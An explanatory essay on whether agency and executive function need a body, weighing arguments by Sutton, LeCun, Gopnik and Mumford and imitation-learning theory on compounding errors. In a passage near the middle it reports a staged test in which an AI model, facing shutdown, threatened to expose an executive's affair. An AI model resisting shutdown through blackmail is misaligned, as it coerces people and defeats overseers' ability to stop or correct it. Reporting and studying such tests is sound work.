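# Whether Agency and Executive Function Must Be Learned Through a Body, and What Training on Text Leaves Out

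## Agency, executive function and how language models are trained

Agency is the capacity to pursue goals by choosing actions and adjusting them to their results. Executive function is the mental processes that control thought and action in pursuit of a goal, such as keeping the goal in mind or holding back a response that would interfere with it. Human beings develop both over a long childhood, while also learning to grab things, crawl and get up after a fall. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, begin instead by learning to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing, and most of what they can do builds on that.

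In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) relay some researchers' argument that humans develop their basic cognitive functions through embodied, goal-driven interaction with the physical and social world. Language models, according to this argument, learn passively from text and so miss the grounding and feedback that would support such development. The argument combines a claim about how children develop with a claim about how language models learn, and "embodied interaction" could mean having limbs, seeing things, learning from one's mistakes or getting hungry.

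### Agency in the minimal sense

The definition of agency above is deliberately minimal. It requires a goal, a choice among actions and some correction based on the results, but not consciousness, intentions or a body. AI researchers have mostly settled on similar definitions. Richens, Rowland and colleagues (2025) define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) counts any system that pursues goals through interaction with an environment as an agent, and *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) uses the same definition.

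Thin definitions leave borderline cases, such as whether a thermostat has a goal. Richens and colleagues argue that the answer depends on the frame of reference one measures from. Butlin, in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, looks at how a system came to behave as it does. Engineers build spam filters and translation tools by supervised learning, in which they show the system inputs paired with correct outputs and adjust it until it reproduces them. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, and training adjusts it according to the reward they earn. Butlin argues that, of the two, only reinforcement learning gives rise to goals, because only it is sensitive to what an output brings about, including the situation the system faces next. If this is right, a network that has only learned to predict text seems to lack goals, as a spam filter does, but it might acquire them through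 some reinforcement learning.

Some definitions of agency require more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes the standard conception in philosophy, which ties agency to intentional action, usually meaning action for reasons. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, objects that starting from human intentional action makes it hard to say anything positive about simpler forms of agency. Barandiaran and colleagues (2009) also use the term "minimal agency", but their notion requires an agent to maintain itself by its own metabolism. Bacteria meet this requirement, but no existing artificial system does.

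### Executive function and its three parts

Psychologists usually divide executive function into three core abilities. Working memory is holding information in mind and manipulating it over a short time. Inhibition is holding back a habitual or tempting response that does not serve the goal. Cognitive flexibility is switching to a new rule or strategy when the old one stops working. Diamond (2013) writes in *Executive Functions* that people need these abilities when acting automatically would be unwise or insufficient, and that planning and reasoning are higher abilities built from these three.

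A parent making a pasta sauce while a four-year-old interrupts needs working memory to remember that the salt is already in and that the onions need another three minutes, and to update that figure after every interruption. The parent needs inhibition to stay at the hot pan each time the child shouts "look!", and cognitive flexibility to switch to a tomato sauce after discovering that the child has drunk the cream.

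The parts of executive function depend on one another. A person has to keep a goal in mind to know which impulses to hold back, and has to hold back distractions to keep the goal in mind. Switching strategy takes both abilities, since the person has to suppress the old approach and keep the new one in mind. Researchers disagree about whether inhibition is a separate ability. According to Diamond, everyone who builds computational models of these processes treats it as a by-product of working memory, on the view that the right action wins if the goal is held firmly enough. But experiments on ageing find that older adults increase their attention to relevant things normally and yet fail to suppress irrelevant ones, which is hard to explain with a single mechanism.

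Much of the case for three parts comes from one study of 137 undergraduates, *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions* (Miyake, Friedman and colleagues, 2000). Each student did nine fairly simple tasks, three for each ability. Miyake and colleagues called the abilities shifting, updating and inhibition. Shifting is roughly cognitive flexibility, and updating is the part of working memory that replaces old information with new. In one shifting task, the students alternated between adding 3 and subtracting 3 down a list of numbers, and the measure was how much longer this took than doing only one of the two. One updating task was to recall the last four letters of a list. One inhibition task was the Stroop test, in which a person names the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour.

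Scores on the individual tasks correlated weakly, generally at 0.34 or less. But single tasks are noisy and draw on skills unrelated to control, such as reading, so Miyake and colleagues estimated what the three tasks in each set had in common and correlated those estimates. These correlations ranged from 0.42 (shifting with inhibition) to 0.63 (updating with inhibition). A model with three distinct but related abilities fitted the data significantly better than a model with a single ability (correlations of 1) or one with three unrelated abilities (correlations of 0). The estimates are imprecise, however, and the 95% interval around the 0.63 runs from 0.30 to 0.96.

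A later systematic review with nearly the same title, *The unity and diversity of executive functions*, covered 46 samples with 9,756 participants and found that the most frequently accepted model varied with age, with only one or two factors in preschool children. The three-part scheme is a useful vocabulary, but it is less reliable as a description of executive function in young children.

It is also hard to test one part of executive function without the others. In the A-not-B task, an infant finds a toy at place A, sees it moved to place B, and must then search at B. Diamond cites success on this task as a sign that infants can update working memory, while *Attention and executive delays in early childhood* (Lee, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) lists it as a test of shifting. An infant who reaches for A may have lost track of the toy, or may know where it is and fail to stop a practised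 reach. The score is the same in both cases. Such tests have the same problem when researchers give them to language models.

People can know a rule, state it correctly and still not follow it, which is especially relevant to a machine that produces text. Diamond describes three-year-olds who sort cards flawlessly by colour and then keep sorting by colour after the experimenter switches the game to shape, even though they can state the new rule when asked. In an experiment by Duncan and colleagues, adults had to follow a plus or minus sign that showed which column to attend to. Those with weak executive function often disregarded the signs if they had first heard instructions for a second task, which they could then ignore, although they could say exactly what the signs meant. Stating a rule correctly is therefore poor evidence of executive function by itself.

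### From predicting text to acting

Training a language model starts with pretraining, the largest stage. Software cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next one. An algorithm then compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that token slightly more probable. This happens over trillions of tokens, and the network's output never changes what comes next in the text.

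*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the data that language models are trained on as "passive traces" of human activity, such as text, code and images. But it also notes that these traces are products of human control. People wrote the manuals, bug reports and corrected second drafts after acting in the world, so a network trained on them starts with a good deal of information about how to break a task into steps, which would otherwise have taken a great deal of trial and error to discover.

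Developers then train the network further, commonly beginning with examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions with good answers or records of a task done well. This is imitation learning, in which the model learns to choose actions by copying an expert. Reinforcement learning follows or alternates with it. Sutton and Barto's standard definition of reinforcement learning, quoted in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), is "learning from interaction what to do". In one form of reinforcement learning, human raters compare the model's answers, and their preferences become the reward. In another, the model attempts practice tasks with a checkable outcome. For example, it writes a program and receives a reward if the program passes a set of tests. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* reports that developers increasingly apply reinforcement learning to whole sequences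 of tool use, so that the model can learn when to search, when to retry and when to stop.

"Trained on text alone" is a fair description of text pretraining, but not of a finished product. The leading models of 2026 also learn from images and have practised on tasks where their own outputs determined the result.

The last step is to use the model as an agent. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) summarizes the change as "Models predict, agents reason, act, and interact." The agent is usually the same network with a program wrapped around it. If a user asks for a fix to a piece of broken software, the program sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model outputs some reasoning and a command, such as one to open a file. The program carries out the command, adds the file's contents to the text the model sees, and calls the model again. The cycle repeats until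 the model's output meets a stopping condition or the program reaches a limit. With suitable tools, the commands can also operate robots and laboratory instruments. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic previewed a common driver layer that lets agents find and operate many kinds of programmable devices.

The model's weights normally stay fixed while this loop runs, so the agent keeps what it learns about its surroundings only while that information remains in the text the model receives or in notes the program saves. It can adjust its next action to the last result, which is enough for agency in the minimal sense, without being permanently changed by the experience. Much of the control is in the wrapper, where human engineers often decide what the agent remembers, how often it retries and when it gives up. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic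 AI* stresses that small changes to this layer can noticeably alter behaviour, which makes it risky to treat an agent's success or failure as a measure of the network alone.

### Four ingredients of embodied experience

Embodied experience is experience gained by sensing and moving with a physical body. For a child, it combines at least four things: a physical body, sensory input, interactive experience (acting, observing the result and learning from it) and bodily needs. Machines and simple organisms can have some of these without the others.

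A welding arm that repeats a fixed program in a car factory has a physical body but learns nothing from using it. An image classifier trained on millions of labelled photographs has received a kind of sensory input but has never acted on it. MuZero, a Google DeepMind program, has no body, but it gained extensive interactive experience by playing chess, Go and Atari video games, and learned them by choosing moves and learning from the results.

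Bodily needs are the ingredient that engineers supply least. The bacterium *E. coli* swims up chemical gradients towards better surroundings, and it dies if it fails to keep its metabolism going. Evolution gave it this strategy, so the individual cell didn't have to learn from its own results how to meet its needs. By contrast, a robot that learns to walk by trial and error has a body, sensors and plenty of interactive experience, but nothing is at stake for it when it falls. A reward signal is not obviously a substitute for needs, because people choose what earns the reward, as *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) notes about reinforcement learning in general.

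Researchers do not use "embodiment" consistently either. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) lists it separately from minimal agency and defines it as the capacity to model how one's outputs affect one's inputs and to use that model in perception or control. Software in a simulated world could meet that definition. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes a continuous two-way link between sensing and acting from autopoiesis, the process by which a living thing produces and maintains itself. It suggests that genuine autopoiesis might require something like an artificial organism.

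### Three claims

With the ingredients apart, the argument about bodies and text breaks into three claims.

- Humans need a body to develop executive function. This is a claim about child development.
- A system trained on text cannot acquire executive function. This is a claim about a method of training.
- Agency consists partly in having a living body. This is a claim about what agency is.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. If children who cannot move freely turned out to develop self-control late, that would tell us something about how human brains develop it, but a different kind of system might still get there another way. If a language model does badly on a test of inhibition, the lack of a body is one possible explanation, but Song and colleagues list others that researchers have proposed that don't involve the body, including the way the network's attention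 mechanism spreads its focus on complex tasks and the training objective of predicting the next token. A model that did very well on the test would not show that infants can develop self-control without crawling.

The claim that training on text is insufficient for agency needs extra care, because almost all the leading models people now use have had further training after text pretraining. If a model plans well after months of reinforcement learning on practice tasks, that does not refute the claim, because the practice may have supplied what the text lacked. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* leaves open whether training on human traces is enough for robust, general-purpose agency or whether interaction is necessary. That question is about interactive experience, which MuZero had without a body.

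The claim that agency requires a living body depends on how agency is defined. Under Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, a program that ran a company competently for ten years would still not be an agent, because it has no metabolism to maintain. No test score could change that, so we can only ask whether the definition is a good one and what it would explain that a less demanding one does not.

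## The argument that text does not teach a system to act

Several prominent researchers hold that training on text cannot produce a competent agent, but they have different reasons for thinking so. Put together, the reasons make an argument like this:

1. Pretraining teaches a language model to predict what people wrote.
2. Predicting what people wrote does not teach a model what would happen if it acted.
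3. Predicting what people wrote does not give a model a goal, so for the model no action is better than any other.
4. To pursue goals competently, a system needs a goal and a grasp of what its actions would bring about.
5. The training and software that developers add after pretraining do not make up for what is missing.
6. Therefore, language models cannot pursue goals competently.

Hardly anyone disputes that pretraining consists of predicting text. The premise about competence is also fairly safe, although it requires more than minimal agency. *E. coli*, for example, moves up a chemical gradient by correcting its course, without foreseeing anything.

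That leaves three premises to argue about. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, relies on all three. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, relies mostly on the claim that text teaches too little about what would happen. Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, makes a related claim about how anyone finds anything out. The mathematician David Mumford and *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* focus more on what developers add after pretraining.

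### Predicting people and predicting the world

In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. In his view, they lack a transition model, meaning a set of beliefs about what will follow from an action. It covers physics, but also matters such as how to travel from California to Edmonton. People build such a model by doing things and seeing what happens, and they can check any part of it by trying again. By contrast, Sutton describes a language model's training data as "here's a situation, and here's what a person did". The people in the data had models of the world, and the network learns to mimic those people.

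LeCun left Meta to build a similar kind of model at a startup called AMI, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. The appeal is that a system able to predict the state of the world after an action can use those predictions to plan, according to LeCun (quoted in Brown University, 2026). Someone moving a wardrobe does this when they picture tipping it, realize that it would hit the lamp, and move the lamp first.

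Patel objected that language models predict what will happen, since you can ask one how a user is likely to respond and get a sensible answer. Sutton replied that the model would answer but would not be surprised if the user did something else, because nothing in it would change as a result. The network's weights would indeed stay the same, but a model does adjust within a single run. If it outputs a command to open a file and the file does not exist, its next command is usually different.

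Sutton's description of the training data also seems too narrow. A lot of text records what happened after an action. In a saved terminal session, a programmer's command comes just before the error message it caused, and a network can only predict the error message well by predicting what the computer would do. Lab notebooks, chess records and accident reports also record actions and their results. Even novels mostly describe realistic consequences, such as a dropped glass breaking. So text does teach a network about the consequences of actions, provided that somebody took the action and the result was written down.

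During pretraining, a network can't try anything nobody recorded, or find out whether its own actions have the effects that other people's had. This premise is weaker than Sutton's but easier to defend. How much the limitation matters depends on what the records contain, and theorists have studied this dependence mathematically.

### How much of the world gets into text

LeCun argues from data volume that text leaves out too much. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported a recent version of the argument in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), based on an interview clip that circulated on X. A typical language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the publicly available text on the internet. At about 3 bytes a token, that is 60 to 90 terabytes (a terabyte is a trillion bytes). A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. If the optic nerve carries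 2 megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 115 terabytes through vision alone. LeCun rounds both totals to 100 terabytes and concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

LeCun has used quite different numbers at other times. In a 2024 Lex Fridman Podcast interview, published as *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he assumed 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each, and 20 megabytes a second for the optic nerve. The blog post *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes a version with 1 megabyte a second. The totals below follow from each set of assumptions and 16,000 waking hours.

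| Version | Text | Assumed rate of vision | Vision by age four | Vision divided by text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lex Fridman Podcast | 20 TB | 20 MB/s | 1,150 TB | 58 |
| *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* | 100 TB | 1 MB/s | 58 TB | 0.6 |
| IT之家 | 60–90 TB | 2 MB/s | 115 TB | 1.3–1.9 |

The conclusion is the same each time, although the ratio changes by a factor of about a hundred. In the 2024 figures, the child has had far more data than the language model, but in the later ones they have had about the same amount, so a shortage of data can't be what holds the model back. The argument then needs another premise, that vision contains something important that text doesn't. LeCun believes this and, according to IT之家, thinks text captures only a narrow, abstract slice of human knowledge and leaves models without sound intuitions about physics, causes and space.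 He may well be right, but comparing byte counts provides no evidence for it.

Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. By LeCun's figures, a child who lies awake looking at the bedroom ceiling for half an hour takes in 3.6 gigabytes, as much data as about 12,000 novels of 100,000 words each. Repetitive data can still teach something, since a child who has watched many things fall has learned that unsupported things fall. But the useful part of that experience is much smaller than the total number of bytes, and nobody knows how much smaller.

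Blind people are a more direct test of whether a developing mind needs those 100 terabytes of vision to become a competent agent. Children blind from birth get none of them and still grow up to run households and companies.

Helen Keller is the best-known case of someone who managed with even less. She lost her sight and hearing to an illness at 19 months old, but she graduated from college, wrote books and campaigned politically for decades. Thorbecke (2026) notes in *The Next AI Race Exposes the Limits of Language* that people often cite her as evidence that language is the best route to intelligent machines, but draws the opposite lesson. When Keller first understood the word "water", her teacher was spelling it into her palm while water ran over her hand, so she connected the word to a sensation and not just to other words.

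Both readings have some merit, but an earlier episode is better evidence about agency. Keller recalls in *The Story of My Life* that before her teacher arrived, she discovered what keys were for and locked her mother in the pantry. Her mother pounded on the door for three hours while Keller sat outside, laughing as she felt the vibrations. She had a goal and a way to achieve it, and she was checking the result, with no sight, no hearing and almost no language.

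Keller is a good counterexample to the idea that agency requires an enormous amount of visual data, though people blind from birth are a better one, since Keller could see for her first 19 months. But her case doesn't support the idea that text is enough, because she had hands, could move freely around the house, and had several years of practice at getting reactions out of her family.

### Whether a predictor can have a goal

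Sutton puts more weight on goals than on data. When Patel suggested that a language model has a goal, to predict the next token, Sutton answered that this doesn't count because the prediction doesn't affect which tokens arrive. He argued that without a goal, there is no right thing to say. A system that learns by reinforcement can judge an action by the reward it earned, while a network in pretraining can only check its prediction against the token a person wrote.

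Sutton adds that this undermines the popular defence that pretraining gives a model useful prior knowledge to build on. Prior knowledge has to be a first guess about something, and in his view a language model has no truth about right actions to guess at.

This argument seems basically correct as a description of pretraining alone. It is also consistent with Butlin's view that a system acquires goals only if its training is sensitive to the effects of its outputs. But it leaves out how much a predictor may have to know about people's goals.

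*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), by the MIT computer scientist Jacob Andreas, argues that training a network to predict text pushes it towards representing the writer's aims. People write for reasons. Someone complaining to an airline may want a refund, an apology, or just to vent, and their next sentence depends on which. A network that represents the writer's aim will predict that sentence better than one that doesn't.

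One of Andreas's examples is a network that OpenAI researchers trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. They found a single unit that tracked whether the reviewer liked the product. When they fixed that unit at a high or low value, the network wrote favourable or hostile reviews accordingly. The network had learned to represent the reviewer's attitude without being explicitly trained to do so, and this representation controlled what it wrote. Andreas claims only that models do this in a narrow and error-prone way.

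A system can represent a goal without having it, just as a crime novelist can work out what a murderer would do next without wanting anyone dead. This distinction is harder to maintain when a program runs the model in a loop. If a user asks for a bug fix, the model might output whatever a programmer trying to fix the bug would type next. The system as a whole then has a goal, chooses actions and corrects them based on the results, which is enough for agency in the minimal sense. It can be an agent even though the user supplied the goal, since employees also get many of their goals from their bosses.

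Sutton could still say that success and failure make no lasting difference to such a network. That objection has force against a model that has only learned to predict text, but much less against one that has also had reinforcement learning, where earning the reward changes the weights. When Patel pressed him on this, Sutton allowed that a model trained to solve mathematics problems can have the goal of finding a proof. He maintained that the physical world is different, because a system has to learn the consequences of its actions there and can't just compute them. This distinction is reasonable, but it moves the argument from goals back to knowledge of consequences.

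Much also depends on what counts as a goal. If only goals about the physical world count, then success at writing software could never show that a model has a goal, and the premise is no longer a claim about what models can do.

### Passing on knowledge and finding it out

Gopnik starts from how knowledge accumulates: "Cultural transmission has two sides — imitation and innovation" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). Each generation copies what earlier generations discovered, but someone has to make those discoveries first.

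*Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) describes language models as "cultural technologies" and powerful "imitation engines" that help people pass on knowledge, as a library does. Children, in Gopnik's account, are more like scientists. The Conversations with Tyler introduction to *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* summarizes her central insight as the idea that babies run experiments and update their beliefs on the evidence. A baby who repeatedly drops a spoon from a high chair is learning something, perhaps about how the person who picks it up will react.

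The contrast between transmission and truth points to a weakness of pretraining, which rewards a network for predicting what people write, whether or not it is true. If developers trained a network only on the books available in 1400, it would learn that the sun goes round the earth, and nothing in its training text would correct it. To discover the mistake, the network would need a way to check what it had read against observations.

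Gopnik's objection differs from Sutton's. She thinks "agent" is the wrong category for language models altogether. The John Templeton Foundation reports her saying that the story of the golem, a clay figure that comes to life and runs out of control, does not capture what current systems are doing. She prefers the story of stone soup, in which travellers promise to make soup from a stone and the villagers supply everything that gives it flavour. The villagers stand for the people who wrote the text. In July 2026, Gopnik's *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026) still used both stories to explain what AI can't do.

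This is a good description of a pretrained network that answers questions, but it seems less apt for an agent that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and changes a line, which no library does. Running the program is a small experiment in Gopnik's sense, because the result could go either way and determines what the agent does next. The 2023 paper's subtitle refers to what models cannot do "(Yet)", and the paper came out before developers were training models on checkable tasks at anything near today's scale.

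Sutton also compares models with children, but gives imitation a much smaller role than Gopnik does. Patel argued that hunting seals in the Arctic takes so many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat safely, that nobody could reason them all out alone, so young hunters have to copy their elders. Sutton accepted this but called imitation a small addition to trial and error, and said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

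In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says a teacher can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but can't tell the child which muscles to move to say "Paris." Javed, Sutton's former student and co-founder at the startup Oak Lab, adds that such instructions wouldn't help, because the same movements would make a different sound in a differently shaped mouth.

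The two examples are more compatible than the argument between Sutton and Patel suggests. One person can teach another the order of steps in a seal hunt through speech or writing, but each hunter has to learn how hard to throw the harpoon by practice. A language model could learn a lot about the order of steps from text, but very little of the physical skill. Many computer tasks don't require much of that kind of skill.

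### What comes after pretraining

If text leaves gaps, later training might fill them. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* gives the most careful account of why this could be hard. The paper argues that brains evolved to control behaviour and make predictions because predictions improve control. Developers of language models work in the opposite order, first training a network to predict as an end in itself and then adding control from outside. The "cut" in the title is the boundary between the network and the program around it.

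The network learns about its situation only through text that crosses that boundary. Tiredness directly affects a driver's attention and caution, but an agent can take into account that it is running out of time, or that its last three attempts failed in the same way, only if that information appears in its input. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that training on records can therefore produce agents that talk fluently about plans but judge poorly whether a plan is feasible and how to recover if it fails.

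But reversing evolution's order is not a fatal defect. Feathers probably evolved for warmth or display long before anything flew with them. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* says it is not arguing that artificial agents must become more like brains. It also describes how reinforcement learning on tool use weakens the cut, because the network takes over decisions that engineers previously had to specify. The paper therefore supports a claim about where agents are likely to be fragile, but not the premise that nothing can make up for pretraining.

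Mumford's *AIs and Humans with Agency* (2026) compares a language model to a brain without its frontal lobe. The back of the human cortex handles the senses and maintains a picture of the surroundings, while the frontal lobe, about 35% of the cortex, directs movement and planning. Mumford argues that human agency takes about 20 years to develop, partly because the frontal lobe's wiring matures slowly and partly because people have to learn from mistakes that no reading could have prepared them for. He suggests connecting one central language model to many separate agents, each of which would join a workplace as an apprentice and get to know its colleagues.

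The 20 years describe how long children take, and part of that time is needed for the brain to grow, so we can't infer how long a machine would need. MuZero, for example, learned to play chess extremely well without going through a child's development.

Mumford's evidence about machines is also mixed. He writes that language models have not so far made decisions affecting the real world, but then describes one that did. Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube, Claude ordered a whole supply of them and emptied its account when they didn't sell. That does look like a failure to foresee consequences, though one an apprentice might also make once before learning from it.

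The other example, however, hardly suggests a missing frontal lobe. In a scenario that Anthropic staged, a model working as an office assistant learned from planted emails that the chief executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down, and it threatened to reveal the affair. The model's fault was its alarming choice of means. It was still able to keep a goal in view, identify an obstacle and choose an action to remove it.

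Patel's later *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* gives a more general reply, that imitation and reinforcement learning are complementary. Models trained with reinforcement learning have won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and written working applications, and the correctness of a proof doesn't depend on what people tend to say. But reinforcement learning could not have produced these results from scratch. A network that outputs random tokens will practically never produce a proof, so it earns no reward and has nothing to learn from. Pretraining gets it to the point where some attempts succeed.

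Patel also compares AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go starting from records of human games, with AlphaZero, which learned entirely by playing itself. AlphaZero was better, but both were superhuman, so starting from human games did not stop AlphaGo from surpassing human players.

Patel goes too far when he describes imitation as reinforcement learning with very short episodes, in which the model guesses a token and earns a reward for being close. Sutton's remark about tokens applies here, because in pretraining the guess never affects what comes next, and reinforcement learning is largely about learning how actions change later situations. The two methods can still work well together.

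Patel also concedes that when the only reward is whether an attempt succeeded, a model learns at most one bit from an attempt that may run to tens of thousands of tokens, while animals learn from everything they see and feel along the way. Patel agrees with Sutton that models need far too much data and do not keep learning once deployed, and expects the eventual successors of language models to look more like what Sutton has in mind.

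Sutton's objection to starting from text is based on the history of AI. He told Patel that one could in principle begin with human knowledge and then switch to methods that learn from experience, but that this has always turned out badly. He speculated that the reason is that researchers become attached to the human knowledge. This is a fair warning about how research groups behave, but it doesn't establish that a network trained on text can't learn to act.

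By 2026 the disagreement looks narrower. Javed told Sequoia Capital that developers can do as much pretraining as they like, and further training after it, but he objects that the learning then stops. Sutton said of current assistants that "their weights never change". He and Javed think this matters because the world is vastly more complicated than any agent, so no training beforehand could cover the particular clients, colleagues and worn-out motors an agent will meet.

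Javed gives the example of people who lose all sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. A network with fixed weights can process a description of such a change in its input, but it can't form new habits in response.

The rule about weights already has exceptions. Javed mentions the coding tool Cursor, which updates its autocomplete model using the behaviour of its many users. Learning from one user is harder, because adjusting a network to a single example tends to damage what it has already learned. Sutton calls this problem "totally curable" with better algorithms, but Javed expects that developers would have to train a new model rather than apply those algorithms to an existing one.

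Sutton wants machines to learn from interactive experience, with or without a body. He told Sequoia Capital that such a machine could be a robot, "but it also could live entirely on the internet". It might route data across the network and get better at it over time, or work as an assistant on somebody's phone. LeCun wants systems to learn from images, video and other kinds of data, which requires sensory input but not limbs. Mumford wants an apprenticeship, but much of the apprentice's work could be done by email.

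## Learning from records of action and learning from one's own actions

Long before language models, engineers trained machines on records of expert behaviour, for example to steer cars and fly helicopters. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, a system learns to predict what an expert did in each recorded situation. Text pretraining is much the same, with a human writer as the expert. Cloned systems can predict the expert very well and still act badly, and the theory that explains why also applies to language models.

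### How small mistakes add up

Suppose a system learns to steer from recordings of a careful driver, and it chooses differently from the driver in one situation out of a thousand. Nearly all the recordings show the car in the middle of the lane, because the driver kept it there. When the system makes a mistake and the car drifts towards the verge, it enters a situation that the recordings hardly cover. The error rate of one in a thousand no longer applies, because it describes the situations the driver encountered. Another mistake is now more likely, and it may take the car further off course.

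Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed that a copier with an error rate of ε in the expert's situations can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal derivation, assuming that a copier that makes one mistake does not recover for the rest of the run.

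1. To make its first mistake at step t, the copier has to get t − 1 steps right and then one wrong. The chance of this is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, which is never more than ε.
2. A first mistake at step t spoils that step and all the later ones, which is T − t + 1 steps.
3. Multiplying the chance by the cost and adding up over all the steps gives at most ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or εT(T + 1)/2.
4. This is never more than T²ε.

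With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the bound T²ε is 10 mistakes. If every step after the first mistake is also wrong, the exact expected number is about 4.9, roughly half the bound. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected number would be only Tε, or 0.1. Even when mistakes persist, about 90% of runs contain none, but the others go wrong for about half their length on average. Doubling the run to 200 steps doubles Tε to 0.2 and quadruples T²ε to 40.

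Ross and colleagues' remedy is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The system first learns from the expert's records and then acts for itself. The expert labels each situation the system got into with the right action. The system then trains on the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats. In the driving example, the expert now has to show how to get back from the verge. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert, and it beat the earlier methods on both.

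If a system has learned to match the expert in the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most uTε, where ε is its error rate in those situations and u is the most that one wrong action could add to the cost if the expert took over immediately afterwards. The proof compares a run in which the expert takes over after t steps with one in which it takes over a step earlier. The two runs differ by a single decision, which is wrong with probability ε on average and, when wrong, adds at most u to the cost. It takes T such changes to get from a run controlled entirely by the expert to one controlled entirely by the system, so the total extra cost is at most uTε.

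Practice on its own actions helps a system most when it can recover from its mistakes. If a mistake sets it back one step and it then recovers, u is 1, and the bound in the example is 0.1 instead of 10. But some mistakes are permanent. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file early on may have ruined the whole run, so u can be as large as T, and the bound is again T²ε.

### When copying is enough

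Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that under some conditions cloning avoids the quadratic growth without any practice. The derivation above treats ε as fixed regardless of the run's length, but longer demonstrations contain more examples of the expert's behaviour. If the copier uses the same weights at every step, an example from one step can improve its behaviour at all the others, so ε should fall as the demonstrations get longer.

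Foster and colleagues bound the chance that the copier departs from the expert at any point in a run. The bound depends on the number of demonstrations and on how many strategies the copier has to choose among, but not on the length of the run. Suppose the bound is 10% for runs of 100 steps, which is roughly the chance of a departure at an error rate of 0.001 per step. With the same number of demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, the bound would still be 10%. Even if every departure ruined the entire run, the expected loss would be at most 100 steps, whereas T²ε would be 1,000 at the old error rate. The bound on the loss grows in proportion to T, as it does with DAgger when mistakes are recoverable.

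The result has four main conditions:

- The copier trains with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes it according to how little probability it gave to what the expert did. Language models train this way.
- The copier shares its weights across steps, which language models also do.
- The expert's strategy is among those the copier can represent.
- The expert is deterministic, meaning that they always do the same thing in the same situation.

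Foster and colleagues also tested the prediction. Clones of a simulated walking robot and of an Atari player did as well on longer runs as on shorter ones, or slightly better. The results of simplified text-generation experiments mostly fit the prediction, with some complications.

People who write text are not deterministic. Foster and colleagues show that when experts vary their choices, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the task's length, and that an expert's corrections can't generally fix this. It is also doubtful that a learner trained on text can represent the expert's strategy, because the writer often knew something that the reader cannot see.

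Correcting a system on the path its own actions take still helps in practice. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to fix bugs in real software projects, with a larger model as the expert. A model with 4 billion parameters fixed 11.2% of the bugs in a standard test set before this training, 22.9% after copying the larger model's successful runs, and 27.3% after DAgger-style training. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 7.7%, 23.4% and 29.8%. Accumulating error therefore seems to be a handicap, but copying alone produced most of the improvement.

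Li and colleagues also measured how far the smaller model's choices diverged from the larger model's in situations the smaller model had reached by itself. With pure copying, the divergence fell to about 0.10 and then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. The rise under pure copying is what one would expect from a system that fits the expert's path more and more closely but has no guidance off that path.

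*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) points out that when a language model agent drifts from the expert's behavior, the drift affects its whole history, including its earlier reasoning, and not just the state of the code. If the agent writes down a bad guess at turn three, that guess is still in its input at turn thirty.

### Mistaking one's own action for evidence

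*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem that can arise even when a system has learned an expert's records perfectly. In one example, a prize is in the left or the right box with equal probability, and an expert who knows where it is opens the correct box every time. The records include which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew. About half of them are "left, prize" and the rest are "right, prize". A system trained to predict these records will correctly predict that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

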